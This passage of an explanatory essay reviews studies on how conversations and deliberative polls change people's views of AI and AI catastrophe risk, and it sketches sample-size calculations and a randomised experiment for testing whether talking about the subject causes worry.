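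*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports on a smaller project focused on AI, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The discussions did little to close the gap.

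AI researchers who had not thought much about AI risk seem to have been easier to influence. In early 2022 an interviewer talked one-to-one with 97 machine-learning researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The researchers reported these effects themselves, there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect need not mean more worry. But the interviews were more like ordinary conversations than the Harvard event was, and their effect apparently lasted beyond the day they took place.

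All this fits the Harvard pattern, in which people new to the arguments changed their views most. That is mildly encouraging for Anna, since her father is certainly new to them. It also suggests that her first conversation with him may matter more than later ones, unless she has something new to tell him.

### Organised discussions have made people more favourable to AI

In a deliberative poll, researchers recruit people who resemble the general population and question them about an issue. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, put questions to experts and answer the same survey again. Meta, which sells AI glasses and chatbots, has organised several of these on AI with Stanford University. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives:

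| Year and main topic | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024, AI agents | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025, AI glasses | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

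The share rose every time. The 2025 forum, held in November with 319 Americans, had a control group that took both surveys, but the published comparison of the two groups covers only their views beforehand, so we can't subtract the change that would have happened without the forum. The two American rows also show how much opinion shifts outside such events. Before any discussion, the 2025 participants were 11.6 points less positive than the 2023 participants had been, a larger difference than the change during either forum.

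People can come to like a technology more and still become more determined to keep it under control, as happened in the 2025 forum. Opposition to glasses that determine automatically when to record rose from 55% to 73%, though about half of that increase could have come from people who previously had no opinion. The share who wanted to control the recording themselves rose from 73% to 86%.

A deliberative poll on the use of AI in public decisions, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, provides stronger evidence. It surveyed a control group before and after the deliberation, and participants became more supportive of using AI after learning about specific uses.

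A Swiss project had a similar outcome. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland who spent four days in November 2025 hearing from experts and drafting proposals. The 39 who answered an exit survey reported a significantly more favourable view of AI on average, though the report does not give the size of the change. The organisers had chosen the participants from 734 people who answered an earlier survey, 63% of whom were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet the assembly's 20 proposals deal with matters such as research funding, retraining, copyright and cybercrime, and none mentions extinction or loss of control. The participants came closest in their preamble, where they call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on its power to make decisions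 autonomously.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll in which 202 participants from across the United States discussed algorithms that make decisions about things like work, healthcare and housing. The poll also had a control group of 273. Neither this poll nor the events above dealt with catastrophe, and a deliberative poll on extinction might turn out quite differently.

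Alice Siu, one of the forums' organisers, says in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* that the rise in positive views at the 2023 forum was especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI. Newcomers also moved most at Harvard, but towards fear. The simplest explanation is that people new to a subject move towards whatever view of it they hear. If so, an enthusiastic neighbour could reassure someone like Peter as easily as his daughter could alarm him.

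### Talking about technology before chatbots

Two surveys have asked about ordinary conversation. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. It asked how often people talked with family, friends or co-workers about new kinds of technology. It also measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, based on questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

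In March, people who talked about technology more were slightly more supportive of AI. But how much they talked did not significantly predict how their support changed by the autumn. Each step up the scale of talk went with 0.04 points less support. In standard deviations, the 95% interval is roughly −0.09 to 0.02. This is compatible with no effect, but also, just barely, with talk making people more opposed to AI by 0.08, the figure the Yale panel study found for perceived agreement on climate.

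What people watched and read seemed to matter more. Among regular viewers of science fiction, the model predicted support of 1.77 for those who often talked about technology and 2.65 for those who never did. The pattern reversed among people who regularly followed technology news, which was mostly positive at the time, with 2.70 for frequent talkers and 2.36 for the rest. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing films may have given science fiction fans more to talk about than benign ones. These figures describe people at the extremes, and the interactions together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support. Still, the results fit the idea that talking strengthens the effect of whatever people have watched or read.

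The study predates ChatGPT by more than two years. When its respondents said what first came to mind about AI, only 56 of the 1,936 (3%) mentioned it taking over or ending the world. The conversations that respondents reported could also be about any technology, such as a new phone.

### Talk that encourages people to use AI

*Indirect Media Effects on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is a rare study with data on how often people talk about AI itself. It surveyed 1,360 adults in Hong Kong in May 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Their average answer for the past month was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). This figure combines conversations with family, friends, and classmates or colleagues, so it doesn't show how many people discussed AI at home.

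People who talked about AI more also thought that others paid more attention to news about it (a path of 0.730). Those who thought so were more likely to believe that people close to them used AI for work or study (0.769) and would approve of their using it too (0.764). Both beliefs went with a stronger intention to use AI (0.344 and 0.412). Multiplying along the two routes and adding them gives the total association between talking and intending to use AI:

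0.730 × (0.769 × 0.344 + 0.764 × 0.412) = 0.42

This effect is not comparable to the Yale study's indirect effect of 0.018 on worry, although it is much larger. The Hong Kong respondents answered all the questions in one sitting, so people who already planned to use AI may have talked about it more. The questions also overlap, because someone who often discusses AI with friends will naturally say that those friends pay attention to it.

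The survey had no questions about catastrophe, but it suggests that people who talk about AI are more likely to see it as something everybody uses. So when Peter and his neighbour swap tips on using a chatbot to plan meals, they may be helping to normalise AI.

### How many people a direct test would need

Researchers could test for the same effect by repeating the Yale panel with questions about AI catastrophe. The number of people needed depends on how small an effect they want to detect and how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (the 5% level), and they usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power).

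With *n* people, the uncertainty in a path measured in standard deviations is about 1 ÷ √*n*. To meet both conventions, the path has to be about 2.8 times that uncertainty (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% power). Squaring 2.8 gives about 7.85, so for a path of 0.08 the study needs

7.85 ÷ 0.08² ≈ 1,230 people

who complete both surveys. Brewer and colleagues came close to this number. The Yale researchers kept 72% of their sample and Brewer and colleagues kept 62%, so a new study would have to start with between 1,700 and 2,000 people. A third survey, which the random-intercept model requires, would raise this to about 2,400 even if 72% stayed each time.

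By the same formula, detecting a path as small as the Yale study's 0.018 for worry would take about 24,000 people. A panel of 1,230 people could therefore show that conversation changes what people think experts believe, but easily miss a change in how frightened they are.

### Randomly choosing who raises the subject

An experiment could settle whether talking causes the worry, which even a very large panel could not. Researchers might recruit pairs of relatives or friends, like Anna and Peter, and survey both people on several subjects so that the listener doesn't guess which one matters. They would then pick half the pairs at random and ask one person in each to bring up AI catastrophe within two weeks. In the other pairs, they would ask one person to bring up something unrelated, such as holiday plans. Because the assignment is random, the two groups of listeners should otherwise be alike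 on average, and both would see the same news.

Researchers would measure the outcome by listeners' answers, which the Yale study did not have. They could survey listeners a week later on how likely and how worrying they find AI catastrophe, and whether they have mentioned it to anyone else. A second survey after six months could show whether any change had lasted. Long follow-ups are feasible. After more than 500 American voters deliberated on other issues in an experiment, researchers surveyed them and a control group again about a year later.

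Split evenly, 1,230 listeners would be enough to detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between the groups. On the Yale study's scale of worry, this is roughly like one listener in six moving up a step. In practice some people would lose their nerve. The researchers would still have to count them in the group they were assigned to, because those who go ahead are probably more persuasive or have friendlier relatives. If only 60% raised the subject, the average difference would shrink to 60% of its size, and the number of pairs needed would rise to

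1,230 ÷ 0.6² ≈ 3,400

Adjusting for each listener's answers before the conversation would reduce this further, to about 1,700 if earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7.

A third group could send the listener an article about AI catastrophe without discussing it. If those listeners changed as much as the ones who had a conversation, the information would explain the change, and Anna could send an article instead of having the conversation. A fourth group could bring up global warming, so that researchers could compare the two topics among the same kinds of people in the same month. The study would then need many more pairs, since the difference between two small effects is harder to detect than either effect alone. It would still cover only people willing to discuss these topics with a relative when a researcher asks them to.
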